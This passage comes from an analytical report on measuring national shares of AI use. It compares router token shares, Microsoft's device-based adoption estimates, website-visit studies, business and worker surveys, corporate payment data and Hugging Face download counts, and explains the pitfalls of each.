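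Whether this amounts to dependence is disputed. eWeek argues that start-ups have spent months building code, instructions and internal tools around particular Chinese models, so leaving them would take substantial engineering work. That may be true of companies that have adapted a model or run it themselves, but customers on OpenRouter often leave models. Even among the early users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, whom Aubakirova and colleagues singled out as unusually loyal, only about 40% were still active after five months. A customer who can adopt DeepSeek by changing one line of code can usually drop it the same way, so a large share on a router is better evidence of current preference than of lasting influence.

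## Use app and website activity by country

Routing platforms mostly serve developers, while most people reach AI through an app or a website. Data on that activity show that American services received about 93% of visits to the leading AI sites in August 2025, but the United States ranked only 21st in the world by the share of its people who used AI in the second quarter of 2026.

The ranking shows how many people in a country use AI, and the share of visits shows which countries' AI they use. When someone in Seoul opens ChatGPT, South Korea's adoption rate and America's share of visits both rise. South Korea overtook the United States in the ranking in late 2025, and Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes this partly to newer models from the American company OpenAI that handle Korean much better than older ones.

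### How Microsoft estimates adoption

Microsoft's AI User Share covers 147 economies and estimates the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the basic formula:

**AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor**

The calculation starts with telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers and tablets send to Microsoft. The researchers look for use of 19 AI sites and apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity of any kind in a month, because people who hardly use these devices may be using AI on another one.

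Many people choose not to send these data. When a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, the researchers blend its result with the global one. For example, if the rate is half the average, the country's result and the global result each count for half.

The researchers estimate how many desktop devices a country has by dividing its active Windows devices by Windows' market share. They then divide that estimate by the working-age population and rescale the result. To include phones, they multiply the desktop estimate by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, then subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both kinds of device. The following example applies the whole calculation to an invented country with 10 million working-age people.

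| Step | Invented inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI use among Windows users | 30% in the country and 20% worldwide, with half the average opt-in rate | 25% |
| Devices per person | 4 million Windows devices, 80% of all desktop devices | 0.5 |
| Rescaled device factor | 0.1 devices per person in the lowest country, 0.9 at the 90th percentile | 0.55 |
| Desktop AI users | 25% × 0.55 | 13.75% |
| Mobile AI users | Mobile traffic is 1.2 times desktop traffic | 16.5% |
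| Users of both | 13.75% × 16.5% | 2.3% |
| AI User Share | 13.75% + 16.5% − 2.3% | 28% |

The rescaling gives the country with the fewest devices per person a device factor of 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile a factor of 1, so the factor isn't the share of people with a computer. A country's estimated AI use therefore depends partly on how many computers per person other countries have.

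The overlap between desktop and mobile users is a larger source of uncertainty. The formula assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that these people probably are more likely to, and expect a slight overestimate, but the error could be larger. If every desktop user in the invented country also used AI on a phone, its AI User Share would be 16.5% instead of 28%.

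The method also assumes that Windows users behave like everyone else. If Mac owners use AI more than Windows owners do, the estimate will be too low in countries where Macs are common. These problems affect the level more than the trend, since the same assumptions apply in every period.

### The latest adoption figures

The world figure reached 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a report Microsoft released on 21 September. The first three columns below come from Microsoft's own reports, including *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last column combines two news summaries, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and one in Thai by InfoQuest (2026).

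| Share of people aged 15–64 using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
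| US rank | 23rd | 24th | 21st | 21st |

The news summaries give different figures for the United Arab Emirates. IT之家 gives 70.1%, which is the same as the first-quarter figure and was probably carried over from it. Its headline also gives the global increase as 1%, but the rate rose by one percentage point, or about 6% of its earlier level.

The US rank is less informative than the rate. The US climbed from 24th to 21st in early 2026 by passing Denmark, Germany and Poland, but all three were within 0.3 percentage points of it. Its rank did not change in the next quarter, and MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) described this as a stall. But the US rate rose by 1.7 percentage points that quarter, compared with 1.0 for the world.

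Comparisons with Europe are especially uncertain because many Europeans opt out of sending telemetry. Blending a high-use country's estimate with the world average lowers it, so some European countries may be further ahead of the United States than the ranking suggests.

Comparisons among poorer countries can be meaningless because Microsoft had enough data to estimate only 111 economies separately and gave the others a regional average. Ethiopia, Tanzania and six of their neighbours all received 6.4%. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), coverage is also limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and the measure leaves out AI features built into other software, such as office programs.

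To convert a country's adoption rate into its share of the world's users, an analyst has to multiply the rate by the country's working-age population, then divide by the number of users worldwide. The United States has roughly 220 million people aged 15 to 64, and the world has about 5.3 billion. At the latest adoption rates, the United States has about 73 million of the world's one billion users, or 7%.

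China probably has many more AI users than the United States despite a lower adoption rate. Misra and colleagues estimated that China had more than 195 million in mid-2025, over three times the American number. That estimate may be too low because their list of AI sites omits Doubao and Kimi, two of China's best-known chatbots.

The estimate for China also depends on the period. Misra and colleagues put Chinese adoption at 20% in their latest three-month average but at 15.4% in their table of countries, a difference of about 45 million people. The table pools data going back to late 2024, before DeepSeek's surge, so its figures lag behind sudden growth.

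### What the companies' own figures add

OpenAI and Anthropic can count their own accounts and requests without estimating how many people own computers. But each company sees only its own customers, so its figures can't show how many people use AI in total or which company's products they prefer.

The companies also count different things. According to Microsoft, OpenAI has ranked South Korea second to the United States in paying ChatGPT subscribers, but South Korea was 18th in Microsoft's own adoption ranking for the second half of 2025. Both rankings can be right, because a count of subscribers favours populous countries where people are willing to pay. The United Arab Emirates, for example, can lead in adoption and still have far fewer subscribers than South Korea.

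Anthropic publishes a measure that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. A country with 3% of Claude use and 1% of the working-age people would score 3. This makes countries of different sizes comparable, but it doesn't show how many people use Claude. A small number of programmers who use Claude all day could give a country a high score even if most people there had never tried AI.

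Claude also has a small share of the consumer market. Its 18.9 million monthly users, a figure from 2025 or earlier, would be little more than 2% of the roughly 800 million AI users implied by Microsoft's estimate for the first half of 2025. A country's position in Anthropic's data is therefore weak evidence of its overall AI use. Neither company offers its services in China, so very low figures for China in their data would not show that AI use there is low.

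### Whose AI do people visit?

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, compares visits from 135 countries to American and Chinese AI websites, using estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb. The comparison covers seven American services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and thirteen Chinese ones, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao. Each service had to come from a major company and receive more than 1 million visits a month, the level below which Similarweb's estimates are unreliable.

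Total monthly visits rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to 8.2 billion in August 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and monthly visits to Chinese services rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025. Visits to the other Chinese services kept growing, so DeepSeek's growth did not come only from taking their users.

| Month | All visits | Visits to Chinese services | Chinese share |
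|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 4.5 billion | 136 million | 3% |
| February 2025 | about 5.9 billion | 763 million | 13% |
| August 2025 | 8.2 billion | about 530 million | 6–7% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the study's totals and rounded shares. For August 2025, Wang and Siler-Evans put American services at 93% of traffic and Chinese ones at "roughly 6 percent". Services from other countries had about 0.15%, so the Chinese share was probably around 6.5%.

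Chinese services' share fell from 13% because visits to them dropped by about 30% between February and August, while visits to American services grew by about half. If Chinese services had kept all 763 million visits, their share would still have fallen to about 9%, so American growth explains more than half of the decline. The rough halving of their share therefore overstates how much of their audience they lost.

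Figures quoted from the study may differ because its abstract describes data through May 2025, while its main results run to August. American services had about 92% of 7.8 billion visits in May and 93% of 8.2 billion in August.

### Take China out of the total

The 135 countries include China, so the 6–7% is not the Chinese share of use abroad. Before R1, Chinese services had a meaningful share of visits only in mainland China and Hong Kong. Measuring their success elsewhere requires removing all visits from China, to both Chinese and American services.

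The published totals don't show how many of the 530 million visits to Chinese services came from China, but we can test a range of values, assuming that nobody in China visited an American service.

| Part of Chinese services' visits that came from China | Chinese share outside China |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 5.0% |
| Half | 3.4% |
| Three quarters | 1.7% |

Similarweb's country data would allow an exact calculation if no one used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from another country. If someone in Shanghai reaches ChatGPT through a server in Japan, the visit may count as Japanese. Removing China from the total would then leave that visit in, making the American share outside China slightly too high. VPNs don't affect the worldwide shares, which depend only on which sites people visit.

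Wang and Siler-Evans assign each visit to the country of the service's owner, even if the model comes from another country. For example, they count a visit to an American website as American even if the site runs an open-weight Chinese model. OpenRouter's shares are instead based on who made the model.

### Where Chinese services gained

The Chinese share of visits rose in all 135 countries after R1. It exceeded 10% in 30 countries and 20% in 11. Between 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, it rose from 5.1% to 35.3% in Yemen and from 0.4% to 4.4% in the United States. Gains were largest in developing countries and in countries with close political or economic ties to China.

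Wang and Siler-Evans found a correlation of −0.25 between a country's GDP per person and the share held by Chinese services in 2025. Chinese services tended to have a larger share in poorer countries, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for political freedom and the previous year's share. But the correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation between countries, so income is a poor predictor of the Chinese share in any one country.

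Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share in 2025 are high in many of the same places, at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. The estimate for China was 89%, which needs separate treatment. DeepSeek use was also two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, which Microsoft attributes to the free chatbot and to promotion with partners such as the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. This ratio does not give DeepSeek's market share in Africa, which would be 8% to 16% if DeepSeek had 4% of users elsewhere.

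DeepSeek's high shares in Belarus, Cuba and Russia may reflect a lack of alternatives rather than a preference for it over ChatGPT. Microsoft notes that American services face restrictions in these markets, or that access to foreign technology is limited. Microsoft also has little telemetry from Russia and Iran, so some of DeepSeek's most striking results are based on the least data.

A large share of a small market adds few users. To find a model maker's share of the world's users, let *P* be a country's working-age population, *u* the share of those people who use AI, and *m* the maker's share of AI users there. Then, adding up over all countries:

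**Maker's share of world users = Σ(*P* × *u* × *m*) ÷ Σ(*P* × *u*)**

Microsoft estimated that 7.6% of working-age Russians used AI in the first half of 2025. If 43% of those AI users used DeepSeek, then about 3% of working-age Russians did. The same calculation gives about 4% in Belarus and 3% in Cuba. Together, the three countries would have around 3.5 million DeepSeek users, less than half a percent of the world's AI users at the time.

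This is only a rough estimate, partly because Microsoft does not say whether its market share counts people or visits. Many people use more than one chatbot, so chatbot makers' shares of users can add up to more than 100%. But the calculation shows why a map of DeepSeek's market share can exaggerate its reach. A count of countries has the same problem, since it gives Yemen as much weight as India.

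These markets could become more important. Belarus, Iran and Russia were among the fifteen countries where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, with increases of 25% to 31%. But Microsoft's report for that quarter did not update DeepSeek's shares, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek gained or lost from this growth.

### Downloads and lasting use

App rankings can make a new product look far more popular than it is. Within days of R1's release, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of the free chart in Apple's US app store. Yet all thirteen Chinese services together received only 4.4% of American visits over the first eight months of 2025.

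A download chart measures new installations, while use depends on everyone who has installed the app and kept using it. Suppose an established app has 50 million users and gains 100,000 a day, while a newcomer gains 300,000 a day. The newcomer leads the chart by three to one, but after ten days it has at most 3 million users, about 6% as many as its rival.

Cumulative downloads are a better measure than an app's position in the rankings, though they also include people who tried the app once. By June 2025, people had downloaded DeepSeek about one-tenth as often as ChatGPT and Gemini combined, which gave it about 9% of the three apps' downloads, according to Sensor Tower data cited by Wang and Siler-Evans. That share is well below what DeepSeek's position in January would have suggested.

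Return visits are a better sign of lasting use than the app chart, which does not measure market share. The worldwide figures suggest that DeepSeek's surge left Chinese services with a larger audience than before, though a much smaller one than at the peak. They had nearly four times as many monthly visits in August 2025 as in December 2024, so the surge was more than a passing fad.

Some people who stopped visiting DeepSeek's website may have kept using its models through other companies. Zhang estimates that these companies receive most of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models. So a fall in visits is better evidence about use of DeepSeek's own chatbot than about use of its models overall.

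### Visits are not people

Similarweb counts visits, so one person who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts as much as ten people who each open it once. The gap between counting visits and counting people is largest in small countries. When World Bank researchers compared ChatGPT traffic per internet user, Brunei, Suriname and St. Kitts and Nevis ranked near the top. Misra and colleagues suspect that a few heavy users or errors in small samples produced this result. Visits, like requests on OpenRouter, also vary widely in length, but Similarweb's totals weight them equally.

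Website data leave out phone apps. Around 15% of Claude's monthly users reached it through a mobile app, according to figures that Wang and Siler-Evans cite, and about 11% of ChatGPT's revenue came through its app. The revenue figure is a weak measure of app use because so few of ChatGPT's users pay. Google's Gemini app has more than a billion users, according to Rijo, but the RAND study counts only visits to Gemini's website.

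AI built into search engines may be an even larger omission. Google received about 100 billion visits in May 2025, compared with 7.8 billion for all twenty AI services in the study. If one in ten Google visits led someone to read an AI-written answer, that would be 10 billion uses of AI, more than the study's total. Counting them would probably raise the American share outside China. Inside China, counting search engines and phones with Chinese AI would lower the American share.

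Two other omissions affect the countries differently. Website traffic doesn't include requests that developers send through an API. API sales made up about 85% of Anthropic's revenue but only 28% of OpenAI's, so the study misses much more of Anthropic's business. It also misses models that people run on their own machines. Wang and Siler-Evans think this lowers the Chinese share, because the leading Chinese models were open-weight and most of the leading American ones were not.

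Nobody has a single count that covers websites, apps and API traffic, so an analyst should report each separately. Adding a billion app users to eight billion website visits would mix people with visits and count many people more than once.

### Why websites and routers disagree

Wang and Siler-Evans check their results against a figure from OpenRouter, where Chinese models processed roughly 16% of tokens in August 2025. That is more than twice the Chinese share of website visits in the same month. They regard the figures as roughly consistent, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

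Price is one likely reason. Chinese companies' lower prices attract developers who pay per token, but people who use ChatGPT for free wouldn't save money by switching to DeepSeek.

The researchers also found little sign that language support or diplomacy explained people's choices. Chinese models had largely caught up in the number of languages they claimed to support. Chinese embassies published 401 announcements about AI cooperation between 2015 and May 2025, and American embassies published 304, but American services received about fourteen times as many visits as Chinese ones in August 2025. Agreements between governments may matter for large contracts, but counting them is a poor way to estimate which services the public uses.

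Wang and Siler-Evans think the quality of the models mattered more. R1 came close enough to the best American models for people to try it, and switching between chatbots takes almost no effort. On this view, the American lead could shrink quickly if another Chinese model offered something ChatGPT lacked. The partial decline after February 2025 is evidence that people can switch back just as easily, although some may have used DeepSeek alongside ChatGPT for a while.

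The RAND data are now more than a year old, and the Chinese share on OpenRouter has since risen from about 16% to at least 58%. Website visits may have shifted too, but probably by less if most visitors still use free services. To find out, an analyst could obtain Similarweb's figures for a recent month, add any new service with more than 1 million visits, and calculate the shares with and without visits from China. Until someone does so, anyone citing the 93% figure in a claim about who leads today should give its date, August 2025.

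## Use surveys of firms and individuals

Website and token counts miss a lot of AI use, including all use of models that companies run on their own machines. Surveys can capture this use, but their results vary widely. In early October 2026, 24.6% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, while a consultancy's survey found that 88% of organisations used it in 2025. Most surveys also don't distinguish American from Chinese AI, so they can't measure each country's share of use.

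### What surveys add

Surveys of workers can pick up AI use that employers don't pay for and may not know about, such as when an employee pastes a letter into a free chatbot from a personal account. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note by a Federal Reserve staff member, cites workplace surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which employees reported using AI without their managers' knowledge or approval.

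Surveys can also show what people use AI for. According to Eurostat figures in BCCCI's *32.7% of EU people used generative AI tools in 2025*, 25.1% of people in the EU used generative AI for personal purposes, 15.1% for work and 9.4% for formal education. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a special set of questions in the Census Bureau's survey, reports that 57% of US firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

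Survey questions about how often or how long people use AI show how intensively they use it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Allen reports that in November 2025 about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs and 35% had used it in the previous week, but only 12% used it daily.

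### Business surveys from 20% to 88%

The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the largest business survey discussed here. It divides about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys each group every 12 weeks, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). About 20,000 businesses answered each round in late 2025. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the survey's national rate of AI use among businesses rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

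According to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The OECD (2026) reports 20.2% for its member countries with data.

In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. Most people know this figure through Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI by a Stanford University institute. The institute describes these self-reported results as directional. It also gives two figures for generative AI from the same survey, 70% in the chapter's highlights and 79% in its text, so anyone quoting either should check McKinsey's original.

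| Survey | Date | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat | 2025 | EU firms with at least 10 employees | 20% |
| OECD, official statistics | 2025 or latest year | Firms with at least 10 employees, mostly excluding finance | 20.2% |
| US Census Bureau | To 4 October 2026 | US firms with any employees | 24.6% |
| OECD, survey of smaller firms | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 2,018 small and medium-sized firms reached online | 61% |
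| Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | November 2025 | 1,032 US executives | 69% |
| McKinsey | 2025 | People answering for their organisations, worldwide | 88% |

Differences between countries can't explain this range. McKinsey's figure for Europe was 91%, more than twice the official share of firms using AI in Denmark, which is the highest in the EU.

Sampling accounts for part of the gap. Inc. Arabia reports that 61% of the firms in an OECD online survey of smaller firms used AI, compared with 17% of small firms and 30% of medium-sized ones in official statistics. The OECD reached the surveyed firms through online platforms, and firms that already do business that way are more likely to use digital tools. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) states that the sample is not representative.

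The wording of a survey question also affects the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "in any of its business functions", and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that the national rate jumped from about 10% to about 18%. A factory that used AI only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Allen's figures imply that the rate rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. Joining the two series would make it look as if AI use had surged within weeks.

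The Atlanta Fed asked firms about seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, and counted those that used any of them, so a warehouse with robots but no chatbot could count as an AI user. Weighted by employment, the rate was 78% for any of the seven technologies and 54% for large language models.

The Census Bureau changed its question again on 19 October 2026. An executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", followed by a note giving the former name (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The national rate was 24.6% before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two surveys, so the new term seems to have made little difference. The rate in health care fell by three percentage points, but it had also fallen by three points in early February, when the wording stayed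 the same.

The survey date and reference period can change how countries rank. The latest US rate of 24.6% is higher than the EU's 20%, but the US rate in late 2025 was lower, at 17–18%. The OECD notes that its figures labelled 2025 include some from 2023 for Canada, Japan and Switzerland. A two-week reference period also excludes firms that use AI only occasionally, for example to prepare an annual report.

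### Adoption by firm, worker and revenue

Small firms make up most businesses in the United States but employ a minority of workers, so the national adoption rate depends on whether an analyst counts firms or people. The table combines Willison's adoption rates, averaged over six surveys up to 4 October 2026, with Allen's breakdown of firms and employment. The 23% for the smallest group is an approximate average of four size classes. The revenue shares are assumed for the example.

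| Employees | Firms using AI | Share of all firms | Share of workers | Share of revenue (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 23% | 95% | 26.6% | 20% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% | 6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% | 9% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% | 65% |
| **National rate** | | **23%** | **34%** | **36%** |

Each national rate is the sum of the rows' adoption rates, each multiplied by its row's weight. By firm, this is 0.95 × 23 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7, or about 23%. This is close to the official national rate, which averaged 23.3% over the same six surveys.

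About 23% of firms use AI, 34% of workers have an employer that uses it, and firms that use it earn 36% of revenue. The revenue figure is based on the assumption that the largest firms earn 65% of revenue. If they earned 80%, the figure would rise only to about 38%.

No choice of weights can bring these data near 88%, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest rate that goes into it, which is 40.7%. Allen attributes much of the difference between the Census Bureau's 18% and the Atlanta Fed's employment-weighted 78% in late 2025 to the Atlanta Fed's focus on larger employers. This seems doubtful, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the Census Bureau's rate at 32% when weighted by employment, which accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points. The rest must come from other differences, such as the wording of the questions and who chose to answer.

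The 34% also doesn't measure the share of workers who use AI, because a company of 5,000 people can count as an AI user when only one person in its marketing department uses it. In late 2025, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, while firms that reported using AI employed only 32% of workers. The first figure should be lower, since not everyone at a firm that uses AI uses it themselves. Part of the gap may come from workers using AI without approval, or from managers not knowing what their staff do. About a tenth of the businesses in the Census survey said they didn't know whether they used AI. The two surveys also cover somewhat different groups, since a survey of individuals can include government employees.

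### How 53% of people can become 16%

Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached 53% "population-level adoption" within three years. The figure covers Americans aged 18 to 64, which the chapter's summary doesn't mention. SmarterX, a marketing blog, then presented it as 53% of the global population. If 53% of the world's 5.3 billion working-age people used generative AI, there would be about 2.8 billion users, nearly three times as many as Microsoft's latest estimate implies.

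Microsoft used device data to estimate AI use at 16.3% worldwide and 28.3% in the United States in the second half of 2025. The same Stanford chapter includes both the 28.3% and another US rate that differs from it by almost a factor of two.

| Measure, 2025 | Population | Method | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI's headline | Americans aged 18–64 | People report their own use | 53% |
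| Microsoft, United States | Americans aged 15–64 | Device data and a statistical model | 28.3% |
| Microsoft, world | People aged 15–64 | Device data and a statistical model | 16.3% |

The gap between 53% and 16.3% is about 37 percentage points. About 12 of those points come from comparing Americans with the whole world, and the other 25 come from measuring the same country in two ways. People who tried a chatbot once may tell an interviewer that they use AI, while Microsoft can miss people who use it only on a phone or inside other software. Neither method gives the true rate, and comparing AI use between countries requires figures produced by the same method.

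Age limits have a smaller effect. Eurostat surveys people aged 16 to 74, and 32.7% of them used generative AI in 2025, according to BCCCI. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, reports OECD figures showing that over 75% of students use it, but only 14% of people aged 55 to 75 do. If people aged 65 to 74 made up 15% of an American sample and 14% of them used AI, the American rate would fall from 53% to 0.85 × 53 + 0.15 × 14, or about 47%. Age would then explain about six of the 20 percentage points between the American and European figures. Question wording and a real difference in use could each explain some of the rest.

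Some countries have rates below 20% even when people report their own use. In Romania, 17.8% of people said they had used generative AI in 2025. Across the EU, the rate is also below 20% if it includes only the 15.1% who used it for work.

### Whose AI do American firms pay for?

All these surveys record a firm that uses ChatGPT and a firm that uses Qwen the same way, as AI users. They can help estimate shares by user, but they can't show how use is divided between American and Chinese models. Payment records can show this for at least some customers.

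Ramp, a US corporate card and bill payment company, publishes a monthly AI Index based on payments by more than 85,000 US firms. Its software identifies AI purchases from receipts and bills, and a firm counts as an adopter in any month it pays for one. A smaller group of customers also lets Ramp import usage data from their AI suppliers, which gives shares of tokens and token spending.

| Ramp's data, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Google | DeepSeek |
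|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms paying the company, September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.1% | not listed | 0.3% |
| Token spending, week to 23 October | 60.5% | 35.1% | 2.2% | 1.9% | not listed |
| Tokens, week to 23 October | 59.8% | 37.2% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

A firm can pay several suppliers, so the shares in the first row overlap. In September, 55.9% of firms paid for some AI and 0.3% paid DeepSeek, which is about one in 190 of the firms that paid for AI.

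Ramp's token figures show the opposite of OpenRouter's, in which Chinese models processed about 60% of US companies' tokens in July. Both can be correct, because they cover different customers and Ramp's token data include only the suppliers that customers connect. If a company connects its OpenAI and Anthropic accounts but not its OpenRouter account, Ramp's total omits the company's use of DeepSeek through OpenRouter.

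To find more of this use, Ramp counts firms that pay model-serving platforms, which offer many companies' models, including Chinese ones. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that these firms rose from 4.5% of AI-paying businesses in January to 5.8% in June. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that by August they made up 6.4% of AI-paying businesses and 3.6% of all firms on Ramp. Ramp believes the true rate for open models is probably lower, since the platforms also sell closed American models. But the count misses firms that run Qwen on their own machines or through Amazon's cloud, so the share of firms using Chinese models could exceed 3.6%.

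Fortune (2026) took the increase as evidence that American businesses were shifting, at least slightly, towards Chinese and open models. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, considers adoption of Chinese models very low and notes that 96.4% of the firms using these platforms in June also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. This suggests that most of these firms have added suppliers instead of replacing their American ones, though they may have moved some of their work to the new ones.

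Counting firms is a poor way to measure AI use because spending is so concentrated. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. The median firm using a model-serving platform spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median AI-paying firm. A few thousand such firms could send a large share of American tokens to Chinese models without much changing the share of firms that pay DeepSeek.

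Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. In its data, 49.9% of retailers paid for AI in September, while the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use in retail at around 14% in early May. The four months between the figures can't explain a gap that large. Surveys may underreport AI use, as Ramp argues, but Ramp's measure leaves out free tools and so should give a lower rate than a survey of the same firms. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, nevertheless describes Ramp's result as more than half of "all businesses".

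Small changes in Ramp's figures mean little. Ramp first put the share of firms paying Anthropic in August at 43.8% and later revised it to 43.5%. That 0.3-point revision was as large as DeepSeek's entire share in September. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, it also changed its method of tracking suppliers in 2026, so it is safer not to combine supplier shares from before and after the change into one series.

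Ramp has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for managing spending on AI tokens. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that surveys corporate AI buyers, has a more direct interest because it has invested in Anthropic, one of the suppliers its survey compares. The results may still be right, but readers need to see the sample and the exact questions to judge them.

### Questions that would identify the supplier

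Statistical agencies could measure national shares of AI use by adding a few questions to surveys they already run. The questions would cover the last two weeks, to match the Census Bureau's reference period.

| Question for a business | Share it would measure |
|---|---|
| Which of these AI products did you use, including AI built into other software? | By owner of the product |
| Which company developed the model behind each product? | By model maker |
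| Did the model run on its developer's service, another company's cloud or your own machines? | By cloud owner, with private use as a separate line |
| Roughly what percentage of your AI spending and requests went to each developer? | By model maker, weighted by money and by volume |

Surveys of firms have to reach someone who can find out which model the firm's software uses. In the Indonesian firm with the contract app, the employee who summarises contracts may know only the app's name, but the person who manages the software could find out that it runs on DeepSeek's model. The survey should include a "don't know" option, and analysts should report those answers on a separate line.

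The sample also has to be large enough to detect small shares. If 0.3% of businesses used a supplier, a random survey with 20,000 responses would include about 60 of that supplier's customers. A survey the size of the Atlanta Fed's, with about 1,000 firms, would include about three, and by chance it could include none or six. Surveys of that size can measure the leading suppliers' shares but can't track the early growth of a small supplier.

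These questions would be most useful in countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya, where American and Chinese suppliers are both foreign, so businesses' answers would allow a direct comparison of the two. Agencies would need to use the same wording and minimum firm size in every country and publish the results by firm, employment and spending.

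## Count downloads of open-weight models

Statistical agencies don't yet ask firms which models they use, so downloads are the main public evidence of which models firms run on their own machines. Most studies rely on figures from Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open-weight models. These figures show Chinese developers ahead of American ones, but estimates of Chinese developers' share of downloads range from 17% to 56%, depending on what each study counts.

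Suppose the Indonesian firm downloads DeepSeek's model and runs its contract app on a server in its own office. The firm's requests never leave the building, and it pays DeepSeek nothing, so its use doesn't appear in token or revenue figures. If it rents the server, cloud revenue will include the rent but won't show which model is running. Large companies also use open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service chatbots.

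### What Hugging Face counts as a download

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, and developers often split a large model's parameters across many of them. Counting every file would record one download as dozens. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the platform counts requests for one particular file, usually a small settings file called config.json. A request that only checks this file's details also adds one to the total, so the count can rise without anyone downloading the parameters.

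According to the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, Hugging Face doesn't count a download when the folder has no settings file it recognises, or when a program fetches only the parameters. Hugging Face overcounts downloads of GGUF, a format for compressed models that people often run on laptops. It counts every GGUF file, so copying a folder with ten compressed versions adds ten downloads.

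The daily download figures Hugging Face gives publishers include repeat downloads by the same user, and it sells data on unique downloaders separately. Users have also seen all-time totals fall from one day to the next, as reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. An analyst who records these totals each day should treat a fall as a revision.

### Why downloads don't measure work

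Automated tests inflate download counts. Many software teams test their programs every time they change the code, and each test may download a model again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests download a small model called OPT-125M that few people use.

Old models can also dominate the totals. Longpre and colleagues found that models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of downloads, which they attribute to outdated software that loads the models automatically without really using them. As of August 2026, no model released in 2026 was among the platform's 25 most downloaded, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Raw totals are therefore a poor measure of which country's new models people are adopting.

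Cached copies make download counts understate use. A cloud company can download a model once, store it and serve thousands of customers from that copy. Hugging Face's count also excludes downloads from other platforms, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

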